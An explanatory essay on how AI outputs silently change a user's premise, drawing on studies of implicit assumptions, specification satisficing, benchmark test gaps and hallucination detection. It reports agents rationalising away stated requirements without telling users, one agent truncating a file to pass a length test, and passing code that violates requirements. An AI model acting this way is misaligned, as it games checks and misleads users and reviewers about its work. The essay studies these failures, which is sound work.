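# Mostly correct AI outputs that change a premise: why the errors are missed and how they spread

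## What an AI answer takes as given

All work starts from premises that the person doing it does not prove. An analyst calculating the cost of serving a customer, for example, first needs a definition of "customer". An AI system doing such work can get nearly every statement and calculation right and still start from a definition, a requirement or even a question that is no longer the user's.

A researcher in the United States described something close to this in *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. For the study, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users over one week in December 2025. The researcher spoke of a "large, slow hallucination", in which the answers sounded confident and agreed with one another while errors too small to stand out built on each other. "Hallucination" usually means false or unsupported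 content that an AI system presents as fact, but the researcher applied it to a whole series of consistent answers. The quotation is too short to show whether a changed premise caused the errors, though it does describe how such an error would look to the person relying on it.

When the interviewer asked how AI might develop in ways that ran against what they valued, 26.7% of respondents named unreliability, making it the most common concern. Respondents named 2.3 concerns on average, so those who named unreliability did not necessarily put it first. Over the whole interview, 37% described unreliability as harming good decisions, including 29% who had seen this happen and 8% who expected it to. Nearly half of the lawyers had experienced unreliability themselves.

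Neither figure measures changed premises. Anthropic's category includes fake citations, plain inaccuracy and the burden of checking, and Claude did the sorting. The sample consists of active Claude users, who had found enough value in the product to keep using it, so it doesn't represent the general public. Even with a larger sample, interviews can only pick up errors that people eventually noticed, as the researcher did.

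### A staffing forecast

Suppose a firm wants to know how many support workers it will need next year. It has 10,000 accounts. This month, 8,000 of them paid, and the firm received 4,000 support tickets. It expects 12,000 paying customers next year and estimates that one worker can handle 400 tickets a month. It gives all this to an AI system in a written brief that includes the sentence "a customer is a paying account".

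The brief is what the user specifies about the task, including what to produce and which definitions and limits apply. It may be one line in a chat window or a forty-page document. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the desk received 4,000 tickets". A step of reasoning derives one claim from others, such as the number of tickets per customer from the numbers of tickets and customers. A premise is something the work takes as given, which can be a fact, a definition, a requirement, a scope or the question itself. The same sentence can be both a claim and a premise. For example, "the desk received 4,000 tickets" is a claim that someone could look up and also a premise of the forecast.

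Philosophers have long distinguished errors in reasoning from false premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines a deductively valid argument as one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true, and a sound argument as a valid one with true premises. Valid reasoning therefore guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true.

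In the staffing case, "a customer is any account" isn't false, since a firm can reasonably count that way, but this firm said it had chosen not to. A changed premise is a premise in the output that differs, without notice, from the one the user stated or intended. To spot one, a reader has to know what the user wanted as well as what is true.

Now suppose the AI system counts all 10,000 accounts as customers. The table sets its work beside the work the firm asked for.

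| | Customer = paying account (the brief) | Customer = any account (the AI's output) |
|---|---|---|
| Customers this month | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Tickets per customer | 4,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.5 | 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4 |
| Tickets a month next year | 0.5 × 12,000 = 6,000 | 0.4 × 12,000 = 4,800 |
| Workers needed | 6,000 ÷ 400 = 15 | 4,800 ÷ 400 = 12 |

The firm hires 12 people instead of 15. When 6,000 tickets arrive each month, each worker must handle 500 instead of 400, or 1,200 go unanswered.

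A colleague who rechecks the right-hand column will find no mistakes. Four thousand divided by 10,000 is 0.4, and 0.4 times 12,000 is 4,800 tickets, which is work for 12 people at 400 tickets each. The firm does have 10,000 accounts and did receive 4,000 tickets. A rate of 0.4 tickets per customer doesn't look strange either. Because the later steps are correct, the error stays the same size, and the rate, the ticket forecast and the number of workers are all 20% too low. Only someone who compares the 10,000 in the first row with the sentence in the brief will find the error.

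This is partly ordinary bad reasoning, since counting all accounts would have done no harm if the AI system had done so throughout. If four in five accounts go on paying, 12,000 paying customers next year means 15,000 accounts, and 0.4 × 15,000 gives the right answer, 6,000 tickets. The error is in the third row, which multiplies a rate per account by a number of paying accounts, with both labelled "customers". But as written, the row multiplies tickets per customer by customers, as it should, so a reader who checks it without going back to the definition has no reason to question it.

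### Load-bearing premises

Most assumptions in a piece of work don't matter much. The staffing forecast also assumes that the firm will still exist next year and that "ticket" will still mean the same thing, but it wouldn't be useful for a reviewer to raise either point.

One test of which premises matter comes from military planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a report by the research institute RAND for the US Army, calls an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans or operations. Dewar's later book of the same name switched to the term "load-bearing" for the assumptions on which a plan's success most heavily rests. In the book's example, someone planning a dinner for two at a seafood restaurant thinks about the table, the weather and the traffic, but never asks whether the guest likes seafood.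 If the guest is allergic, the rest of the planning is wasted, which the planner could have prevented by asking beforehand.

According to Dewar, any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions. Most are unstated, and most are either not load-bearing or in no danger of failing. The few risky ones are mixed in with the trivial ones, and the people who wrote the plan may be the last to notice them. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans appeared to assume a continuing economic boom, and the planner was taken aback. Writing assumptions down helps, but Dewar and colleagues had observed earlier that some remain unstated even after an organisation has listed the others.

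That work addresses premises that fail because the world changes. In the staffing case, the world stays the same and the AI system changes the premise. The work's test, changing the premise to see whether the conclusion changes, applies to both. Changing the meaning of "customer" changes the answer from 15 workers to 12, so the definition is load-bearing for this decision. If the firm had only wanted to know whether ten workers would be enough next year, both columns would have given the same answer, no, and the slip would have done no damage. Nobody can tell from the output alone whether a premise is load-bearing, because that depends on what the user means to do with the result, including uses that come up later.

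People who work with data often have to choose between two ways of counting. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about OpenAI's own data. The company keeps about 70,000 datasets, many of them similar, and one employee complained about how long it took to tell tables apart: "Some include logged-out users, some don't." A count of users from the wrong table would be a true count of something else, much like the 10,000 accounts.

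An implicit assumption is a choice that the output depends on but the request did not state. If an employee asks about business growth without giving dates, OpenAI's agent may ask which period they mean, and if it gets no reply it may use the last seven or 30 days. That may well be the period the employee wanted. Xu and colleagues built the agent to print a summary of its assumptions beside each answer, so the employee can object if they read the summary and recognise which line matters.

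### How the work changes hands

A changed premise would be a smaller problem if the person who wrote the brief also did the work, because that person knows what "customer" means here and would probably notice a wrong number while typing it. Increasingly, though, people delegate the work to an AI agent, a system that can search files, run programs and carry out many steps on its own. Somebody reviews the agent's result, and other people or other agents build on it.

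Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people delegate in short instructions that leave much open, so besides doing the work, the agent interprets the task, decides how to carry it out and chooses what to report back. They collected 6,623 accounts of failed delegation from Reddit posts. In 13.0% of them the agent had ignored an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it had departed from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved. These categories are close to changed premises but broader, since an agent can disobey an instruction about method without altering what the work takes as given. They also include only failures that somebody noticed. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the failures that participants rated as more severe were also the ones they rated as harder to notice. Participants were rating written scenarios,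 and the study did not test whether people would spot the failures in real work.

The tasks people give AI have quickly grown larger. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. The share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An automated classifier estimated the hours, and the sample covers only users who let OpenAI train on their data, so the exact shares call for some caution, but the growth is too large to be noise. The largest requests tend to come first in a conversation, followed by narrower corrections. If the agent misreads the first request, those corrections may all refine the wrong task.

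More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point in a week. The heaviest users inside OpenAI spend their time delegating, monitoring, reviewing and coordinating several streams of work. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI's staff are far from typical. Roughly two-thirds of outside users never ran two agents at once in the week studied. Still, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

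All this makes review more important. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes the same shift in science, where digital work moves from execution to steering and checking, and adds that complex agent systems record too many steps for people to go through. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents (AI systems that edit, run and test code by themselves and report when they are done), cites one study in which verification took up 22.4% of programmers' working sessions. It also cites evidence that people who repeatedly review agents' code changes come to approve more of them and comment less. These reviewers may have grown careless, or the code may have deserved approval. Neither finding concerns changed premises in particular.

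At the staffing firm, the manager who wrote the brief might pass the forecast to a finance colleague, who checks the sums and approves a budget for 12 salaries. The personnel department then advertises 12 jobs. The number 12 is now in three documents, but the 10,000 it was calculated from is in one that nobody has a reason to reopen. The budget and the advertisements can both follow correctly from the forecast.

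A silent defect is an error that passes every check the user has, so no error message or failed test alerts anyone to it. A changed premise can be a silent defect. Researchers have studied silent defects in computer code much more closely than changed premises, so much of the evidence bears only indirectly on changed premises.

Some open questions are about definitions. An AI system has to fill gaps in almost every request, so when does filling a gap change a premise, and does the result differ from a hallucination? The others call for evidence. Why do capable people approve such work, and why do tests and AI reviewers pass it? How far does the error spread once other software depends on it, and does the same kind of error occur in legal briefs, summaries and mathematical proofs? For a firm about to hire 12 people, the practical question is which check would have caught the mistake, and whether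 it would have cost less than being three workers short.

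## When a mostly correct output has changed a premise

Users leave details out of their requests, so an AI system has to make choices they never mentioned. Researchers have defined these choices most precisely for code, where they can run two versions of a program on the same input and see whether the results differ.

### Implicit assumptions in code

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives three conditions for an implicit assumption in code that a language model has written from a prompt, meaning the user's written request:

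- The prompt does not state the assumption, because it is ambiguous or leaves a gap.
- The code behaves as if the assumption were true.
- At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the code behave differently on some input that the prompt allows.

One of Wu's examples is a common interview exercise: given a list of whole numbers and a target, find two numbers that add up to the target. For the list 4, 7, 2, 9 and the target 16, most people would answer 7 and 9. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a seven-line function that instead returns the positions of the two numbers, which are 1 and 3 because programmers count from zero. The prompt allows either answer. The function also stops at the first pair it finds, as if there could be only one, and returns an empty list when there is no pair, where another programmer might have raised an error. If the next program needs the numbers themselves,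 it will add 1 and 3 to get 4 and continue without an error message.

Wu lists a fourth assumption in the same function, which uses extra memory to save time. This one fits the definition less well because a slower method would normally return the same answer. The behaviour differs only if running time counts as behaviour.

More worryingly, a model may write a login system that stores passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that is now weak. Users can log in and the functional tests pass, but the system violates any modern security policy.

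Wu collected 180 programming tasks with ambiguous or incomplete prompts and counted 676 implicit assumptions in the resulting code, with an average of 3.8 per task and at least two in every task. The assumptions fall into six categories. Assumptions about input appear in 86% of tasks, error handling in 81%, performance in 76% and data format in 75%. Assumptions about storage (4%) and security (3%) are rare, but that reflects the choice of tasks. These two types appear only in the 30 tasks that Wu wrote specially, not in the 150 taken from standard collections.

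GPT-4o listed the assumptions, and two developers checked the list only for those 30 tasks. They agreed that 110 of 111 entries were valid, and Wu kept 109 after they settled their disagreements. The total for the other tasks is less certain, though it is unsurprising that short prompts leave three or four things open. More importantly, Wu counted choices, not errors. For example, code has to do something when no pair adds up to the target, and returning an empty list is reasonable.

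Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, place the assumption in the requirement instead of the code. They define a hidden assumption as anything that a competent software architect would have to take as true to implement a requirement correctly, but that the requirement doesn't state. They separate this from ambiguity, where the stated words have conflicting meanings, and from vagueness, where the stated words are too imprecise. Their examples don't always fit these distinctions. In one, the word "quickly" conceals a limit of 200 milliseconds, which looks like vagueness. Still, their definition, unlike Wu's, recognizes that an unstated assumption can be the wrong one for the people who asked.

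### From an assumption to a changed premise

An implicit assumption becomes a changed premise when it differs from what the user wanted and the output doesn't mention it.

Suppose the person who asked for the two numbers wanted to print them on a page. The function changes a premise because it returns positions instead, and nothing in its name or description indicates this. The same seven lines would change no premise if the person had wanted positions all along.

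Wu's definition covers only gaps, so it also needs to include outputs that contradict something the user wrote down, as the staffing forecast did when it counted unpaid accounts as customers.

An output contains a changed premise if it uses a premise that differs from what the user stated and doesn't point out the difference. Where the user's words leave the matter open, the premise is compared with what the user intended. Whether the change does any damage depends on whether the output's conclusions rely on that premise.

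Unstated intentions are the difficult part, especially when there is no user to ask. This problem arises in coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audits these benchmarks and divides the behaviour of a reference solution into what the task description states, what it implies and what is incidental. An AI system has to reproduce the stated behaviour and can ignore the incidental behaviour. Which behaviour counts as implied depends on what a reader can be expected to infer. In one task, a program had to write its output to a file that the user names. The reference solution handles file names that contain a colon, but the description doesn't mention colons and many AI-written solutions fail on them.

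Yao and colleagues used the AI models themselves to decide which unstated requirements a reader can infer. If at least half of the models usually implement a requirement, they count it as inferable and expect the other models to implement it too. If most models skip it, they attribute the omission to the task description. This is a sensible way to be fair to the models, but as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, models can share a misreading, and then none of them is faulted for it. A user who meant what most models missed would still have the wrong program.

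### Six forms

The invented cases below show the main ways a premise can change. In each one, the rest of the output is correct and doesn't mention the change.

| Form | What the user asked for | What the output took as given |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a gap wrongly | "Sort the orders by date", meaning the delivery date | The date on which the customer ordered |
| Replacing a stated requirement | A trip for under €5,000 including travel | A limit of €5,000 before travel |
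| Widening or narrowing the scope | A summary of complaints from all the shops | Only the shops that file complaints online |
| Redefining a term | The number of active members, "meaning people who came this month" | Everyone whose membership hasn't expired |
| Answering a nearby question | Whether a leaflet brought in new customers | Whether the number of new customers rose after the leaflet went out |
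| Dropping a qualification | Safety advice based on a data sheet that calls a paint safe indoors if the room is ventilated | The paint is safe indoors |

The forms overlap. Counting every account as a customer both redefines a term and widens the scope, and the choice of label matters little. The evidence needed to find the change varies more. Anyone who has the request can see that the trip plan omits travel costs, but checking the paint advice requires the data sheet, and only the user knows which date they meant for the orders.

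*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) records a clear case of a model replacing a requirement. The paper alters a famous puzzle in which a population of breeding rabbits grows along the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, read this as "temporarily infertile" and went back to the Fibonacci sequence, which would have been the right answer to the original puzzle.

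### Hard cases

Many implicit assumptions are harmless because they are right. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied the programs a model writes when it is given the same incomplete request many times. Often all the programs behave alike, which they call semantic collapse. The collapse is benign if the programs follow the reading the user intended and detrimental if they follow another. By our definition, only the detrimental kind can involve a changed premise. Richter and Papadakis point out that the two kinds look identical to anyone who doesn't already know the intended program.

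An output that discloses the changed premise falls outside the definition, though it can still be bad work. If the complaints summary opens with "covers only shops that file online", the user may be annoyed but can ask for the rest. What counts as notice is somewhat vague. A comment on line 340 of a program is notice to the next programmer but not to the manager who ordered the program, and a column heading such as "accounts" may not alert someone who thinks in terms of customers. A fair test is whether the person relying on the output would see the notice and understand that the output departs from what they asked for.

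An AI system may also be right to change a premise. Say a user asks for invoices with 19% tax and the correct rate is 20%. Using 20% helps the user if the output mentions the change. If the output doesn't mention it, it has still silently changed a premise, and the user may send out invoices that disagree with the contract. Silence is also a problem because models "correct" things that were never wrong. One of the puzzles that Jang and colleagues wrote stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a puzzle about moving discs between pegs). A model treated this statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

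An AI system can change a premise and still reach the right answer. Suppose a school asks whether a 50-seat coach is big enough for the 38 pupils going on a trip. The system counts all 45 pupils in the year and correctly says yes. The error does no harm until someone uses the figure of 45 from the same document to order packed lunches and orders seven too many. It therefore makes sense to distinguish a changed premise from a wrong conclusion, since people can reuse the premise for other purposes.

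Sometimes the user supplies the false premise. If a shop owner asks for a staff plan for a public holiday on 3 May, and 3 May isn't a holiday, an AI system that draws up the plan has made a mistake but hasn't changed a premise. The same is true if a user types "exclude" when they meant "include" and the system does what they typed. The definition therefore considers the user's intentions only where their words don't settle the matter. Otherwise, a system that followed clear instructions exactly could be said to have changed them.

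The hardest case is a user who hasn't decided what they want. Someone who asks for a list of "our best customers" may never have considered whether this means the biggest spenders or the most loyal. The output then makes an implicit assumption but doesn't change a premise, because the user had no intention for it to differ from. If the user later decides that they wanted the most loyal customers, saying that the AI system changed the premise would be hindsight. Users are often undecided in this way, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that people often begin with vague or inconsistent goals and work out what they need as they go. Experiments rarely allow for this. Richter and Papadakis, for example, take the intended program from the benchmark's own tests, so every task has one right reading. That makes the results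 measurable, but it probably overstates how often a real user would object.

### Where the model's premise comes from

Models tend to fill gaps in the most usual way. Richter and Papadakis tested this with three models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They requested ten programs for each task and checked whether they behaved alike. One task was to find the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. The benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. Claude consistently returned the largest number of any kind, which seems the natural reading of the task, so ten more attempts would not have helped.

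On simple exercises, roughly one task in ten led to ten programs that were wrong in the same way. The share rose to between 23% and 55% when the researchers used deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of the descriptions. These figures come closer to measuring changed premises than most, though they also include ordinary programming mistakes. On harder, competition-style problems, the share was between 18% and 32%, and removing information from the descriptions made almost no difference, which suggests that difficulty contributed more to those failures than misreading did. The gaps were artificial, so the study shows how models handle gaps but not how many gaps real requests contain.

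Models seem to be drawn to familiar problems in a similar way even when there is no gap. Jang and colleagues changed conditions in well-known mathematics problems and counted only the attempts in which the model's early reasoning had registered the new condition. On altered problems from a US mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got 49% of these attempts right, and a comparable ordinary model got 59%. Each figure has a margin of about seven points, so it's unclear whether long reasoning made the problem worse, but it clearly didn't eliminate it. All these models are now old, and the rabbit example is better evidence that the error exists than of how common it is today.

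In a conversation, a model can also guess early and then keep to the guess. Most of this research originates with *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which reports an experiment in which a simulated user revealed a complete instruction piece by piece. Models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The proposed explanation is that an early solution contains wrong assumptions, which then conflict with what the user says later. Only two of the six kinds of task allowed the comparison, because in the other four the models nearly always answered straight away. The result is also a correlation, and the conversations in which models waited may have differed in other ways.

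Liu and colleagues found the same drop in newer models. GPT-5.2 solved more than 90% of tasks across four areas when it was given complete instructions, but 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces. They regard the early guess as a rational result of training. Developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive answers, so a model with too little information guesses what a typical user would want and answers that. When the real user adds another piece of the instructions, the model may treat it as approval of the guess.

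Liu and colleagues argue that bigger models can't solve this, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That is true of the first message, but it doesn't explain the final answer, because by then the simulated user has revealed everything. When the researchers had a second model rewrite the conversation as one clear instruction, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6%. Training may help too. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports teaching five small open models to answer a piecemeal request as they would answer a complete one, and concludes that this kind of failure is "largely closeable".

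Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much of the damage comes from the model's own earlier guesses. They took 2,973 finished conversations from five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from zero to one, much less than expected if the guesses were the main problem.

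Some conversations show much larger effects than the average. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with a complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final answer. That figure is generous because each conversation got about six tries, so some would have improved by luck. A control experiment on one of the models suggested that luck wasn't the whole explanation. Most single replacements changed nothing. An early guess therefore ruins some conversations, but such guesses don't account for most of the drop.

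An agent working alone, with no user to interrupt it, can also settle early. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran an agent ten times on each of 100 factual questions and compared the model's internal activity across the runs. On 21 questions the agent was nearly always wrong and mostly gave the same wrong answer. Its internal activity was about as uniform on these as on the questions it got right, and the small difference could have been chance. The study used a 2024 model and measured wrong answers in general, not changed premises, but it suggests that an agent's consistency across runs is weak evidence that it has understood the task.

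### Talking oneself out of a requirement

In the cases so far, the model may never have produced the right reading. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that produce it and then abandon it. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking an option that is good enough.

The definition builds on an idea that the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out in 1997, known as the satisfaction argument. A program meets a requirement only given certain premises. Take a lift that must open its doors only at a floor. A controller that opens them whenever a sensor reports a floor meets this requirement if the sensor is accurate, and not otherwise. Wang and Zhang apply this to an agent's own premises. Let D be the task description, r a requirement in it, and B everything the agent takes as given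 at the moment it commits to a choice, including conclusions it has drawn along the way. Specification satisficing occurs when three things are true:

- The agent considers a choice that meets r given D.
- It commits to another choice it has considered, which does not meet r given D.
- It accepts that other choice, because the choice does meet r given B.

"Considers" means only that the agent raises the option in its reasoning. Since the chosen option fails under D and passes under B, B must contain a premise that doesn't follow from the task description. Wang and Zhang call this premise the "reason".

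The main example involves cattrs, a software library that converts raw data into structured records. Suppose the first of a record's three fields converts properly and the other two fail. The task was to write a function that repairs the failed fields with new data "while preserving structured fields", that is, without changing the first. The agent initially planned to apply the new data only to the failed fields. To keep the original error message for any field that remained broken, which nobody had asked for, it then switched to merging all the new data with all the old. This overwrites the first field if the new data includes it. The agent noted that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", interpreted "preserving" to mean that the field would still exist, and went ahead. The finished program passed 67 of the benchmark's 69 tests.

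Redefining the requirement like this is one of four kinds of reason Wang and Zhang found. An agent may also decide that some situations the requirement covers will never arise, that a weaker version is good enough, or that a conflicting requirement takes priority.

To find out how common this is, the researchers interrupted agents just before they wrote any code and asked them where they had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. Across 113 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna reported 90 cases in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 cases in 105. The reports describe what the agents were leaning towards, and some agents were still undecided. Two AI systems sorted the reports, and an author reviewed only the ones they disagreed on. The numbers show that agents very often consider departing from the task, but they don't measure how many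 departures would have reached the finished code.

The wording of the question mattered. Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, presents it as coming from the people who wrote the task and might revise it, so the agent advises on the task description instead of judging its own work. A second message then explains that this was untrue and that the task stands, and tells the agent to list alternatives to each choice it reported. The agent then checks each choice against the description and finishes the job. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of tasks solved rose from 44.3% to 50.2% over four runs, while the cost per task rose from $0.64 to $0.90. Having the agent criticise and revise its own work in the ordinary way solved 46.2% of tasks and cost $2.02 per task.

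When the researchers asked the question directly, without the adviser role, the success rate was 43.4%, the same as with no intervention, compared with 49.6% for the full method. That fits their theory, because an agent that has accepted a choice would not report it as a mistake. But these are single runs, and the difference is seven tasks out of 113, so the effect of the role-play needs a larger test. The overall improvement is better supported, since it also appeared with other models and on a second benchmark.

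Specification satisficing and changed premises only partly overlap. An agent can change a premise without satisficing if it never thinks of the right reading. If it satisfices and says so in its final report, it has departed from the task but has told the user. Wang and Zhang didn't examine the agents' final reports, but their study is the closest look so far at a stated requirement changing inside a model's reasoning. It shows that the model sometimes has the information it would need to warn the user.

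### What tests reward

Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the program passes a fixed set of tests, and developers use similar tests to reward models in training. Yao and colleagues investigated how much these tests miss. For each of 4,487 attempts that had passed their benchmark's tests, an AI agent looked for requirements the attempt might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and another AI agent agreed that the task description required the tested behaviour. The attempts came from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

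Of the passing attempts, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement. Counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. This share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, where only 28 attempts had passed. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were written by hand to avoid this weakness.

This figure covers every kind of silent defect that violates a requirement, not only changed premises. It includes cases the agent overlooked and outright cheating. One agent that had to make a compressed file smaller cut off the end so that a test comparing lengths would pass. Some of the 1,545 attempts surely rest on a changed premise, but Yao and colleagues didn't sort them that way.

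They do suggest a reason why a model might learn to neglect requirements. Rewards based on tests give no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check. Suppose one program preserves the first field of the record and another overwrites it, and no test checks that field. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the faithful program, and may even teach the model to avoid it if it takes more work. Yao and colleagues add that the software around an agent often instructs it to make minimal changes. They offer both as possible explanations and measured neither. The first is plausible and compatible with what Wang and Zhang saw. Their agents had no way to observe whether a choice was right, so they weren't exploiting a test at that moment, but training could still have made them more likely to accept a convenient reading.

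Better tests would presumably change what models learn, but they are difficult to write in advance. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues had an AI agent strengthen the tests after reading only the task, the existing tests and the reference solution. The stronger tests caught 13.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected. When the agent could also examine a sample of actual attempts and reuse what it found, the figure rose to 72.4%, at 15.4% of the cost of a full audit. However, about half of the attempts that this method rejected had passed the full audit.

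Newer models differ considerably in how they handle what a request leaves open. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, adds instructions about behaviour to tasks that a reference model could already solve. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent completed the task and gave an acceptable final reply but broke one of these instructions. Instructions about when to ask the user and when to go ahead were among those that models broke most often, though GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of them.

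## How a changed premise differs from a hallucination

When an AI agent finishes a task but breaks one of the user's instructions, some researchers say it has hallucinated and others say it has made a different kind of mistake. Both groups can cite published definitions, because the meaning of "hallucination" has changed several times.

### What researchers call a hallucination

The term "hallucination" entered language research through machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the original text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They define a hallucination as any part of a summary that the source document doesn't support, even if it is true. In one example, a model summarised an article about the London mayoral election and added the year, 2016. The year was correct but wasn't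 in the article, so they call it a "factual hallucination". But when the models added information from outside the source document, it was wrong more than 90% of the time.

Then people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, and "hallucination" came to mean a false statement about the world. In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) put both meanings into one scheme. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, from the text the user supplied or from the output's own logic. In their example of a departure from instructions, a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris, which is true but isn't a translation. *Reliable and Responsible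 Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same scheme and still counts text that contradicts the instruction as a hallucination.

Other definitions depend on how the error appears to the reader. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, describes hallucinations as outputs that seem plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also require the error to be stated confidently. A wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but maybe" doesn't count, because it warns the reader. Of the 91 papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

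*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input, regardless of whether it is true. If a model's training data ends in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but isn't a hallucination by this definition. If a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is a hallucination.

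### Point by point

The table compares a changed premise with a hallucination in the everyday sense of the word.

| | Hallucination | Changed premise |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | A statement in the output | Something the output takes as given |
| Can every statement be true? | Only if unsupported true statements count | Yes |
| What a checker must know | The facts, or the source document | What the user stated or intended |
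| Does looking up a source expose it? | Usually, if there is a source | Only if the source shows what the user asked for or relied on |
| Does it vary when someone asks again? | Sometimes | Sometimes |

In the staffing forecast, for example, checking the firm's records would reveal nothing wrong, while checking the brief would expose the error.

The two errors can also occur together. If the AI system had made up a figure of 3,000 tickets and calculated the workload from that, it would have both hallucinated a fact and changed a premise. Looking up the number of tickets would expose both errors.

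### Asking the same question again

Many hallucination detectors rely on the property in the last row of the table. A model usually produces its answers with some randomness, so a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a detector in *Nature* that uses semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers vary in meaning. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy over the groups (*Self-Attention as Transport*, 2026). Grouping by meaning lets it count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer.

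The entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If a model answers a question ten times and gives one answer five times, another three times and a third twice, the entropy is about 1.49 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *p* is 1 and the entropy is zero.

An AI system that always counts every account as a customer will answer "12 workers" ten times out of ten. The entropy of those answers is zero, as it would be if the system had answered "15 workers" ten times. The method measures how consistent the answers are, so it can't detect an error that the model always repeats.

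In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats when asked the same factual question again. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all of them had the same wrong meaning. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, one detector, semantic entropy, scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. All the models date from 2024, and the study covered trivia and science questions, not changed premises.

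Tan and colleagues had more success with a second model. They gave it the first model's answer and trained a small classifier on the internal activity of both. On self-consistent errors, scores were between 0.81 and 0.93, up from between 0.75 and 0.86 with the first model's activity alone. This works partly because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. A much larger model from another company repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one model had made a self-consistent error. The method may work less well for changed premises, since two models that both fill a gap in the most common way would choose the same wrong reading.

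Kim and colleagues asked two small models each question in up to 30 phrasings with the same meaning, and also varied the instructions and the amount of randomness. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. (Other researchers use "confabulation" for errors that do vary.) With ten phrasings, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. When the researchers also invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, and most of the earlier confabulations became admissions of uncertainty. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the confabulations that remained.

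Even when rewording a question can fix an error, a user who rewords it once will probably get another wrong answer. For a typical semantic illusion, only 13% to 17% of the phrasings led to the right answer.

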